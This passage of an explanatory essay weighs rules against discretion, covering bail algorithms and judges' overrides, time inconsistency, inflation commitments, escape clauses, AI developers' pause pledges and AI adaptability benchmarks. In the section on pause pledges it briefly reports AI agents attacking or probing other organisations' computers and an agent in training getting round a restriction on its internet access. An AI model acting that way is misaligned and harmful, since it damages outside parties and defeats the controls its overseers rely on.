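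Judges in several US jurisdictions, on the other hand, often overrule algorithms, and Green finds that they typically do so in harmful ways. Officials can defer too much and interfere too much for the same reason, which is that they cannot tell when an algorithm is wrong. They then sometimes follow its errors and sometimes reject its correct advice. Telling them to trust the algorithm more, or to trust it less, only changes how often they make each mistake.

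An experiment by Sele and Chugunova offers more direct evidence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that people monitoring an algorithm in that experiment were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, which is when intervention was most needed.

Green also objects that putting a person nominally in charge makes a bad algorithm easier to defend. If the software recommends jail for the wrong person, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the judge who signed the order. Rather than let algorithms run alone, he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A company could likewise test its purchasing staff on past orders, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, before relying on them to catch the software's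 mistakes.

### Unequal treatment and self-protection

Discretion also lets people treat similar cases differently. Kentucky changed its bail system so that a defendant's risk score determined a recommended default, which judges could override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes research by the economist Alex Albright, who found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants with the same score.

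It is less clear whether the reform made racial inequality worse overall. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that risk assessment in Kentucky had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across regions. She also found that the reform's effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Unequal overrides show that judges used their discretion unfairly, but they don't show that judges would have been fairer without a score to override.

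Judges may also consider their own interests when making decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm advised it.

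Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

These effects would probably appear in companies too. A buyer who gets bad copper can blame the purchasing software if he followed it, but has to explain himself if he overruled it. If the company punishes bad purchases only when he overruled the software, he may stay silent even when he has a good reason to overrule it. But he may use overrides to favour his friends if the company never reviews them.

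### Aims that the score leaves out

Defenders of discretion reply that these studies judge people by how well they predict one outcome. A decision-maker may have private information that greatly improves a few decisions but hardly affects the average, or may pursue aims that the score does not measure. An auditor who scores the copper buyer only on price and prompt delivery will count refusing to buy from the polluting smelter as a mistake.

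For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months observing a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. They argue that child-welfare algorithms concentrate on risks and shortcomings, so they may help avoid harm without improving children's lives. Caseworkers also have to consider a family's strengths and which services are available. The study shows what caseworkers think about, but it did not measure whether children did better when caseworkers departed from an algorithm's score.

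The reply is weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they had no other legitimate aim to pursue. The researchers also found similar results when they counted only violent offences or only missed court dates, and when they analysed defendants separately by race and age. They acknowledge that such a comparison would be much harder in sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may properly pursue several aims.

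Discretion does not guarantee the individual attention that its defenders value. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, who found that simple decision trees using only a few facts could accurately reproduce UK bail decisions. People who are free to consider everything may still follow a crude rule of their own.

The same paper suggests letting judges override a rule when its data contain errors, when a case has unusual facts, or when morally relevant information was not available to train the algorithm. A company could let its buyers override a rule on similar grounds. But a buyer can defend almost any bad decision afterwards by appealing to an aim that nobody measured. The company can limit this by having buyers record their reasons before the results come in. Someone can then check a claim that a supplier's certificate is forged, and the owners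 can say whether they care enough about the company's name to refuse a purchase that would damage it.

### Whether overrides help more when conditions are new

Most of this evidence comes from repeated decisions in fairly stable conditions. Bail courts and call centres see similar cases every day, so a formula has plenty of data and a person has little to add. The case for continuing discretion mainly concerns changes that nobody listed in advance, so it depends on whether people make better overrides when the rule or model becomes less suitable. A few studies address this question.

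Fildes and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. A computer produced each forecast from past sales, and staff could then adjust it. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast helped less often than lowering it, apparently because staff were too optimistic.

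A likely explanation is that staff made large changes when they had specific news, such as a sales promotion or the loss of a major customer, and small ones when they were tinkering. This fits Meehl's example, in which the observer has one decisive fact. But many promotions are planned months ahead, so a company could add them to the formula. The study shows that people can use information the computer lacks, but it shows much less about how they handle events nobody foresaw.

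Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) used a field experiment at a car-parts retailer to study merchants' overrides of software that recommended which parts to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced profits on mature products but increased them on newer ones, whose sales were still growing and for which past data were a poor guide. The company would therefore have done best by allowing overrides only on the newer products. It could have written that policy as a rule, since it knew the age of every product.

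Staff answering a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some scores wrong, which provided another test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They could look at the family's records themselves and apparently noticed that the score did not fit. Green mentions this case as an exception to his general finding.

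Other evidence suggests that people also see changes that have not happened. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been charged with a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. They acted as if the world had become more dangerous, although the case was almost no evidence about those defendants and misconduct rates did not detectably change. In a company, a buyer whose supplier has just gone bankrupt may start to treat every late reply from other suppliers as a sign of trouble.

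The evidence on new conditions is limited. These studies use the size of an adjustment, the age of a product and a software fault as proxies for novelty, and none measures how people respond to a large, unexpected change that affects many decisions at once. They support claim (3) when a person has a specific, checkable fact that the rule omits, or when a model has little relevant data, but they do not support letting people depart from a well-tested rule on a hunch in ordinary cases.

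The mid-Atlantic bail court might have provided a more direct test, but its data stop on 16 March 2020. The pandemic had ended officials' in-person interviews with defendants, so the jurisdiction stopped using the algorithm. Officials made that choice once, for the whole system, and it required a different skill from the one the researchers had measured. They had to recognise that the algorithm could no longer work as intended, not predict how a particular defendant would behave.

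## When binding promises do better, and how to leave a way out

Kydland and Prescott argue that an official can do worse with discretion than with a rule, even if she has none of the weaknesses that researchers found in judges and hiring managers. She may know the facts, weigh them correctly and want what is best for everyone. She can still do worse because other people act before she does, based on what they expect her to do.

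One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. But once houses stand there, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they know this.

Suppose 100 households would each gain $20,000 by building on a flood plain instead of elsewhere, provided they stay dry. Without a levee, floods would cost each of them $70,000. A levee costs taxpayers $4 million. Once the houses are built, the government compares $4 million for a levee with $7 million of flood damage and builds the levee. Each decision made sense at the time, yet the country has spent $4 million so that households could gain $2 million. If the government could bind itself never to build a levee, each household would expect to lose $50,000 by building on the plain, so all of them would build elsewhere and the country would be $2 million better off.

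Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Not building a levee is the best plan to announce, but the government no longer wants to follow it once people have moved in.

In a simplified form of the paper's mathematics, let *g* be what the government does later, *x* what people do beforehand, and *S* the result for society. A government choosing *g* in advance should keep adjusting it until

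∂*S*/∂*g* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*g*) = 0.

The second term is the effect of *g* on what people do in anticipation. An official who decides later ignores it, because by then *x* has happened. She makes the right choice if expecting *g* doesn't change what people do, or if what they do beforehand makes no difference to society. Otherwise she will usually choose wrongly, however good her information is.

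Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the cheapest course for patients is to cancel the patent, but few people would seriously propose this as a general policy, because it would discourage the next inventor. Kydland and Prescott also mention proposals in the 1970s to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters correctly said that such a tax could not affect past investment, but it could affect future investment if companies came to expect more such taxes.

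Fagan cites Kydland and Prescott's paper for the value of managers' flexibility. He says in a footnote that discretion is optimal when policies change the environment, including people's behaviour. Kydland and Prescott argue nearly the opposite, because they find that discretion fails under those conditions. Fagan's copper example still holds despite this mistake. A single buyer on a world market hardly influences the price of copper, so nobody sets that price in anticipation of what the buyer will do.

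Suppose instead that the company needs a special grade of copper that no other customer wants. To make 10,000 tonnes of it, a smelter must build a $15 million furnace, or $1,500 a tonne, and spend another $7,000 a tonne running it. The company offers $9,000 a tonne, which would leave the smelter a profit of $500. But once the furnace is built, the smelter would accept any price above $7,000 rather than shut it down, so a loyal manager with full discretion would offer $7,200. The smelter foresees this and doesn't build. If the next best source charges $9,600, the manager's discretion costs the company's owners $600 a tonne, or $6 million in all. A fixed-price contract would get the furnace built, even though it looks like a loss of options when one considers only the buyer.

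### What kind of rule

According to a footnote, Kydland and Prescott's defense of rules began as an attempt to show how governments could use optimal control theory, a method for choosing the best action at each moment. They at first thought the problem of expectations was minor.

Kydland and Prescott then simulated a government that varies a tax credit for investment in order to steady the economy. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government picks the best policy given that estimate, firms adapt to the policy, and the economists have to estimate again. In one simulation, the economy improved for two rounds and did worse after the third. The process settled on a policy that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another simulation, the swings in the economy grew with every round. These results depend on numbers that Kydland and Prescott chose, and they say their models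 are far from a tested theory.

The rules they recommend can be contingent, meaning that the action a rule prescribes can depend on anything people can observe. Their mathematics allows this but excludes choosing afresh each time. They prefer simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and they suggest that changes Congress makes to monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years.

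Kydland and Prescott show that a government can gain by binding itself against temptations it can foresee. They would make rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations", but they don't say who decides what counts as an emergency, or how to write a rule for circumstances nobody has thought of.

### Inflation and the value of a promise

Economists most often study time inconsistency through inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give the government a loss in each period of

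½*a*π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. The first term is the harm that inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprising people, such as the temporary fall in unemployment in the example of the Lucas critique. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so Barro and Gordon put the benefit to the government at about $10 billion for each 1% of unexpected inflation.

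Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The government cannot change what people already expect, so it weighs only the harm and benefit of a little more inflation. The extra harm is π and the extra benefit is 2, so it chooses π = 2. People can work this out, so they expect 2. Because the inflation surprises nobody, it doesn't raise output, and the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. If the government could promise zero inflation and people believed it, the loss would be zero.

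| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A believed promise, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A believed promise, broken | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The bottom row shows why promises alone are weak. A government that people trust can gain 2 by deceiving them. The government in this model has this incentive even though it isn't selfish, because the surprise benefits the public in the year it happens.

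Reputation may hold the government back. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one year and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero gains 2 now and costs 2 next year. As a loss next year counts for somewhat less than a gain today, the government will cheat. It may keep a less ambitious promise, however. If it promises inflation of *p*, cheating gains ½(2 − *p*)² now and costs 2 − ½*p*² next year. If it counts next year's losses at a fraction *q* of this year's, it will keep the promise only if

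*p* ≥ 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

A government with *q* = 0.9 can credibly promise inflation of about 0.1. If *q* is 0.5, perhaps because ministers expect to lose office, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.67. Reputation can therefore partly replace a binding rule, but it is less effective for governments that care less about the future. Governments could credibly promise lower inflation if people stayed suspicious for longer, but the model doesn't determine how long they will.

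The problem arises only if *b* is positive. A central banker who doesn't want to push unemployment below its sustainable level has nothing to gain from surprising the public, and could have complete discretion without causing extra inflation. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, wrote in the 1990s that he had never encountered this temptation there. Appointing such a person may therefore replace a rule, although the public still has to believe that the government has done so and will not remove them.

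The problem remains serious in more recent models. In Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues' *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a central bank that cannot commit itself allows inflation to rise permanently after certain lasting changes in the economy, such as a drop in competition between firms. Inflation first overshoots its new level and then slowly declines to it. They calculate that the economy is much worse off than it would be under a policy of targeting inflation. Like Barro and Gordon's figures, this result is about a model economy.

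Flexibility and guarantees are separate matters. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, treat discretion as the kind of rule that "provides no guarantees about the government's future behavior". A central bank that changes interest rates every month according to a published formula is flexible but still guarantees how it will act. A bank that has left rates alone for five years gives no such guarantee if it might do anything tomorrow.

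### Hayek on arbitrary power

An older argument for binding governments would apply even if people's expectations had no effect on the economy. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote that a government under the rule of law acts by rules it has announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its coercive power and can plan their lives accordingly. He wanted to reduce the discretion of officials as far as possible.

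This is consistent with Hayek's defence of the man on the spot, cited earlier as an argument for letting the copper buyer decide. The man on the spot is a private person using his own knowledge for his own purposes, and he can do so only if he knows what the state will do. Hayek compared good laws to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave on the road, and bad ones to orders telling them where to go. An official who can grant or refuse each journey has power over drivers even if she refuses hardly any, because they may avoid criticising her party for fear of being refused.

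Hayek was concerned with coercion, so his argument applies unevenly to executive decisions. A minister who can close a factory, or exempt one company from a tax, has the kind of power he feared. A ministry buying paper has much less of it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek accepted that officials need discretion in managing the government's own property and staff. A company's copper buyer can't coerce a smelter in Hayek's sense, except perhaps where the smelter has no other customer.

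He knew that his remedy also has a drawback, which is that rules announced in advance will sometimes produce the wrong result in a particular case. He thought governments should generally apply them anyway, because people can plan around a known rule. Locke, who allowed the executive to act against the letter of the law for the public good, would have made an exception in such cases. The two could agree on a rule that allows exceptions but imposes a heavy penalty on the executive for using them.

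### A price for breaking the rule

A promise of zero inflation is a poor one to keep through a war or a banking panic. In *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, Tucker describes the conflicting expectations people have of a central bank. They expect it to set interest rates systematically, but in a panic they expect it to come to the rescue, which may mean lending to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere.

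The usual solution is an escape clause, which allows departure from a rule under stated conditions or for a stated penalty. Stating the conditions, however, again requires listing future circumstances in advance, which is difficult. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, imagines a government that tells its central bank to aim for 2% inflation and to deviate in recessions, bank runs, natural disasters, wars "and much besides". That last phrase is so broad that it might also allow the bank to deviate to help the government win an election.

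A promise can leave a way out without a list of exceptions if breaking it carries a penalty. In a model Lohmann published in 1992, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss or overrule the banker if it accepts some political damage. In ordinary times, the government would gain too little from overruling the banker to justify the damage. In a very large shock it would gain enough, so the banker, anticipating this, gives way just far enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile. Inflation therefore responds to the emergency without the government ever overruling the banker.

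Barro and Gordon's loss function illustrates the idea with simpler numbers than Lohmann's. Suppose *a* is always 1, and *b* is 2 in nineteen years out of twenty. In the twentieth, a crisis makes extra inflation much more useful, and *b* is 6. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be. The banker would like zero inflation every year, but the government would choose inflation equal to *b* if it took over. The government therefore gains ½(*b* − π)² by taking over, where π is the inflation the banker has chosen.

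Suppose overruling costs 2. In an ordinary year the government would gain ½ × 2² = 2 by overruling a banker who chose zero, which only matches the cost, so the banker can hold inflation at zero. In a crisis it would gain ½ × 6² = 18. The banker therefore raises inflation to 4, at which point the government would gain just ½ × 2² = 2 and leaves the decision alone. Other costs give other results:

| Cost of overruling | Inflation in ordinary years | Inflation in a crisis | Average loss |
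|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full discretion) | 2 | 6 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −0.36 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | −0.28 |
| 18 or more (strict rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule is much better than full discretion, and a rule with an exception that carries a suitably high penalty is a little better still. If the penalty is too low, the government starts to use the exception to give in to ordinary temptations, and at a penalty of 0.5 it would do better with no exception at all. The exception's advantage over the strict rule is small here because crises are rare. It would be larger if they were more frequent or more severe.

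A company can put such a price in a contract. Suppose the copper buyer's company may cancel the five-year agreement if it pays whatever the smelter has not yet recovered of its furnace's cost. The smelter can then safely build the furnace, and the company will cancel only if its circumstances change so much that cancelling is worth the payment. The parties only have to estimate the smelter's loss, which is usually easier than agreeing in advance on what those circumstances might be.

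A government that dismisses a central banker faces a political penalty that no law sets out. Lohmann argues in a later article that an audience imposes this penalty. Voters can remove the government, wage negotiators can demand higher pay because they expect inflation, and investors can move their money abroad. She calls these audience costs. A promise carries no such penalty when the people who hear it can neither notice a breach nor do anything about it.

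Audiences differ in how well they can tell a good excuse from a bad one. When France tied the franc to the German mark, French voters could easily see whether the government kept its word. But after German reunification, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set policy for German conditions that France did not share. France may have had good reason to abandon the link, but Lohmann doubts that most voters would have listened to the explanation. The Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. A small group of economists, bankers and wage negotiators paid attention to that target and followed the reasons for the misses, and the bank's reputation did not suffer.

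Specialists can forgive a justified exception, but they are too few to remove a government. Lohmann thinks the Bundesbank worked well because several audiences watched different parts of it, including regional governments that guarded their right to appoint members of its council. She supports this with historical cases but does not measure the penalties. In the example, the best penalty for making an exception was 2, and a penalty of 0.5 was worse than allowing no exceptions. A government can choose its audience to some extent, but it can hardly set the penalty that precisely.

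### Binding most decisions but not all

Lohmann's exception is for rare and extreme events. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, gives a different reason to leave some decisions open, which is that someone who always follows a known rule is easier to game. This reason holds even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose the copper company's software asks each new supplier whether its copper is high or low quality, and then orders between 0 and 100 tonnes. Suppliers know their own quality, and all of them want the largest possible order. If the software orders more from those who answer "high", everyone answers "high". To get useful answers, it has to make both answers equally attractive on average. But then suppliers have no reason to tell the truth either, and may as well answer at random. If they do, the company learns nothing, and the software cannot react because it keeps following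 its rule even when the answers are uninformative.

Now suppose the software decides 90% of cases and a manager decides the other 10%, chosen at random after the supplier has answered. The manager works out what each answer indicates about the supplier and orders accordingly, up to 100 tonnes if she is sure the supplier is good and nothing if she is sure it is bad. The company programs the software to order about 11.1 tonnes more, on average, after answer B than after answer A. Since the software decides 90% of cases, its orders give the supplier an expected gain of 0.9 × 11.1 ≈ 10 tonnes from answering B instead of A.

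Suppliers will use both answers only if the two are equally attractive, so A has to make up those 10 tonnes in the 10% of cases that the manager decides. This requires her to order 100 tonnes more after A than after B, the largest difference possible. She will do that only if every A comes from a good supplier and every B from a bad one. If suppliers answered at random, she would treat A and B alike and they would all switch to B, so random answers are no longer stable. The small chance of meeting a person who interprets the answers makes them informative for the software too.

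The software can make only limited use of this information because it must keep the two answers almost equally valuable to suppliers. It can still choose between arrangements that are worth about the same to suppliers but not to the company, such as a guaranteed order for 50 tonnes and an even chance of 100 tonnes or nothing. If impure copper needs an expensive cleaning process that costs the same for any quantity, the company may prefer to take all or nothing from a weak supplier and a moderate amount from a strong one.

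Iakovlev shows that, under his assumptions, a company gets the best guarantee against bad outcomes by committing most of the time, but never all of it. The guarantee here is the result under the least favourable pattern of behaviour that the arrangement allows. If the company could count on suppliers to behave in the way that suits it best, full commitment would be at least as good. He also has to exclude the case in which every supplier gives the same answer, because no arrangement of this type prevents it.

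The model has not been tested against data, and it requires the manager to interpret each answer correctly, although the answer's ordinary meaning may be misleading. In one of Iakovlev's examples, good suppliers would in effect call themselves bad, and bad ones good. Bail judges and hiring managers in studies made much simpler mistakes than misreading such a code. Still, the argument gives a company a reason to keep a person involved even if the person is no more accurate than the software, and this reason wouldn't show up in comparisons of accuracy.

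### Central banks and a simple rule, 2021 to 2023

Central banks offer a rough test, because economists can compare what they did with what a formula would have prescribed. The best known is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. It sets the interest rate at

2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*,

where π is inflation and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 2% and output at its sustainable level, the rate is 4%.

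In the autumn of 2021, US inflation was about 5% by the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. If output was near its sustainable level, the formula gave an interest rate of 8.5%. The Fed kept its rate close to zero until March 2022, then raised it quickly, to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023. By this rule the Fed started late, but its rate was close to the formula's by the end of 2023, when inflation was below 3% and the formula gave about 5%.

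A promise may have contributed to the Fed's delay in raising rates, even though the delay looks like a failure of discretion. In September 2020, the Fed said it expected to hold rates near zero until employment had recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it for some time. It said this to persuade people it would not raise rates too early. When inflation rose in 2021, raising rates quickly would have meant going back on that statement.

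It is also unclear whether following the formula would have been better. Shortages of supplies such as microchips caused some of the inflation, and a rate of 8.5% could not have fixed them. Inflation came down while unemployment stayed below 4% throughout 2023, which many economists had thought unlikely. But by then people had lived through the fastest price rises in four decades, which earlier action might have reduced. In the spring of 2020, when output collapsed, the formula would have prescribed a rate well below zero, and the Fed had to rely on lending and bond purchases, which the formula does not cover.

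Economists also disagree about why inflation fell. According to OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026), a column from a research group on central banking, the economist Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan argues that the Fed's credibility did more than its rate rises, because everyone knew it would never tolerate a spiral of wages and prices. The column agrees that credibility mattered but argues that it works through markets and exchange rates. If either account is right, the Fed could act late with less harm because people expected it to act eventually. That expectation is a form of the reputation that Barro and Gordon modelled, and the same delay might have done far more harm under a central bank without it.

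### AI developers' promises to pause

Companies that build advanced AI have made promises about decisions they expected to face later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in a 2023 policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

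The reason is that if a careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies may build the most capable systems, and the company that stopped will have less influence over how they do it. On this view, the old pledge could have made the world less safe in the situation Anthropic wrote it for.

Critics reply that the new condition removes the promise where it was most needed. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing and might do so without a promise. A company with rivals close behind is under the most pressure to continue, and the policy no longer requires it to pause. The change also fits the pattern of time inconsistency, since a pledge to pause requires little sacrifice while the dangerous models are years away and a great deal once they are close.

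Both arguments have force, and the disagreement is partly about what sort of promise would work. Suppose two companies are level. Each would prefer that both paused, but would rather continue than pause alone. If each promises to pause only when it has a clear lead, neither pauses. If one promises to pause unconditionally, it could end up pausing alone. Both could get what they want by each promising to pause if the other does, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

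Anthropic's original pledge was also a weak commitment by the definition used here, because the company that made it could rewrite it. In Lohmann's terms, its audience was mainly specialists, employees and some customers. They could criticise the change, but they evidently could not penalise the company enough to prevent it. Some of them may have accepted the argument about competition as a fair excuse.

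Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to stop some of their work after incidents in which AI agents had attacked or probed other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it was pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

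These decisions show that a company with discretion may use it cautiously, even when it has strong competitors. By deciding late, the companies could also stop the particular activities that had gone wrong without having described those failures in a policy years earlier. A pledge tied to a list of dangerous capabilities might have required a much broader pause, or no pause at all.

They are much weaker evidence about whether promises are necessary. Outsiders hear about the pauses companies make but seldom about the times managers considered stopping and carried on. The August pauses were partial and lasted weeks, so they did not test whether either company would stop for a year while a rival overtook it. They also came after incidents that were already embarrassing, when continuing as before would have had drawbacks too. And nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done in August if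 its old pledge had still been in force.

A pause also comes too late to serve the main purpose of a promise, which is to change what others do beforehand. A rival deciding in January whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do in June. The events of August may lead the rival to expect more caution, as a good record does in Barro and Gordon's model, but they don't guarantee it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and committed the company to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. A conditional promise needs someone to check whether a company has really paused, and evaluators who work inside it could do that. They might also be able to distinguish a justified exception from an excuse, as the Bundesbank's specialists did, but they can penalize a company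 for breaking a promise only if the companies let them publish what they find.

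## Whether an adaptable machine can take the place of a person

A company can keep its copper purchases flexible without leaving them to a person. An AI agent can read that a smelter is on fire, look for another supplier and place an order, even if its instructions never mentioned smelter fires.

### Instructions that change with the facts

Casey and Niblett use the term "microdirectives" for the commands that machines would derive from a lawmaker's goals. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes their example of a dashboard that shows a speed limit of 51.2 miles an hour to a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The limit changes when the rain stops, without any change to the legislation.

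A microdirective tells people in advance exactly what to do, as a rule does, and fits the circumstances, as a standard does. Casey and Niblett therefore expect the trade-off between rules and standards to disappear. A copper buyer's screen might show an instruction at 9:40 to buy 212 tonnes from one supplier, and another at 9:55 to buy 180 from a different one. The buyer would have nothing left to decide, so the company might as well let the software place the order.

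Casey and Niblett accept that people must still set the law's broad objectives, much as a passenger picks the destination of a self-driving car. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) notes the law professor Aziz Huq's objection that their proposal assumes the law has a single goal, such as efficiency. Even the speed limit has two goals, safety and short journeys. Driving 20 miles at 51.2 miles an hour instead of 55 takes about 1.6 minutes longer. A machine can estimate how many injuries the slower speed prevents, but someone has to decide whether preventing them is worth 1.6 minutes of everyone's time.

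Casey and Niblett also describe a darker version, in which the machine enforces its own instructions. It switches off the surgical equipment instead of telling the doctor that surgery would be negligent. A doctor with information the machine lacked could not act on it.

### Businesses in parts

Fagan expects owners to divide a business and hand machines the parts that rules can govern, perhaps as separate entities, but he does not claim that machines can run every company. For example, many people want a human accountant in case of an audit, so a tax company can let software prepare the returns and keep people for the audits. Software can also adjust a product to its customers. A newsletter can print more of the kinds of stories that readers spend longest on, and Uber's prices rise with demand without a manager raising them.

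The copper company could divide its purchasing in the same way, with software reordering standard copper from approved suppliers and a manager approving new suppliers. The difficulty is that an order can stop being routine, for example when an approved supplier's workers go on strike. Either the software has to detect the change or a person has to be watching for it.

Fagan thinks people will monitor adaptable machines less and less. He imagines tax software that scans the tax code and updates its own advice. At first, the company's directors might have specialists check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors need only make sure it stays better, perhaps by doing little more than confirming that someone has installed the latest version. He points out that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. Owners might even delegate the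 big-picture monitoring. He mentions International Holding Company, in the United Arab Emirates, which uses AI to observe its board.

Making sure that software stays better than people requires comparing their results, and some decisions provide far more data for this than others. Suppose the tax software makes a mistake on 1% of returns and specialists make one on 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need to check about 770 returns from the software and 770 from the specialists. A large tax company can do that every year, but a board that uses AI to choose which rivals to acquire might complete only one acquisition a year, and could wait a decade to learn whether each one was a good decision.

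The calculator is also a special case, because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. If the company dismisses its specialists once the software outperforms them, it loses the people it would need for the next comparison. Fagan's prediction is therefore most convincing for frequent tasks with answers that someone can check. He himself observes that every corporation today still relies on managerial discretion.

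### From written rules to trained judgement

AI developers have also faced the choice between rules and discretion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The 2023 version was largely a list of separate principles. In the new one, Anthropic explains the reasons behind its guidance at length and generally favours good judgement over strict rules.

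Anthropic gives two reasons for caution about rigid rules. The familiar one is that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when someone follows them rigidly. The other applies only to trained models. If engineers train a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person, the model may learn more generally to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs, which would change its behaviour in cases the rule was not about.

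The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic thinks firm rules make sense where mistakes would be very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. The last reason resembles Barro and Gordon's case for rules, and it also applies to a buyer whose suppliers know he is soft-hearted. The document describes Anthropic's aims, and how closely a model follows them has to be tested. Still, a company can now use a machine whose maker has tried to give it something like a manager's latitude.

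### Unfamiliar games

Whether an adaptable machine can cope with change is partly an empirical question. In his 2022 essay, Fagan predicted that AI would make deep inroads into areas of law as closed as chess and go, but that open and fast-moving areas would "befuddle" it. A go champion who changed the rules would beat AlphaGo only until it had retrained, which might not take long. In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and within three days surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

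A machine can have a serious blind spot even when its task has not changed. In 2023 an amateur Go player named Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the usual rules against KataGo, a program that plays far above the human level. He used a weakness that researchers had found with another program, encircling KataGo's stones in a pattern that it evaluated incorrectly.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of tests released in March 2026, measures how well AI systems learn in unfamiliar surroundings. Each test is a simple visual game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the tests, the player gets no instructions and is never told the objective. The player has to try things, guess the aim from what happens, and plan how to reach it.

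*Schema* (2026) sets out the scoring. In a game with *L* levels, level *l* has a weight of *l*/(1 + 2 + … + *L*), so later levels count for more. If a first-time human player needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system earns that level's weight multiplied by (*h*/*a*)² or 1.15, whichever is smaller. The total cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first four in as many actions as the human player scores 10/15, or 67%. If it needs twice as many actions on each level, it scores only 17%, so trying every possible move earns very little.

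When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7%. Astra got this score with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets models carry forward only the notes they select. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

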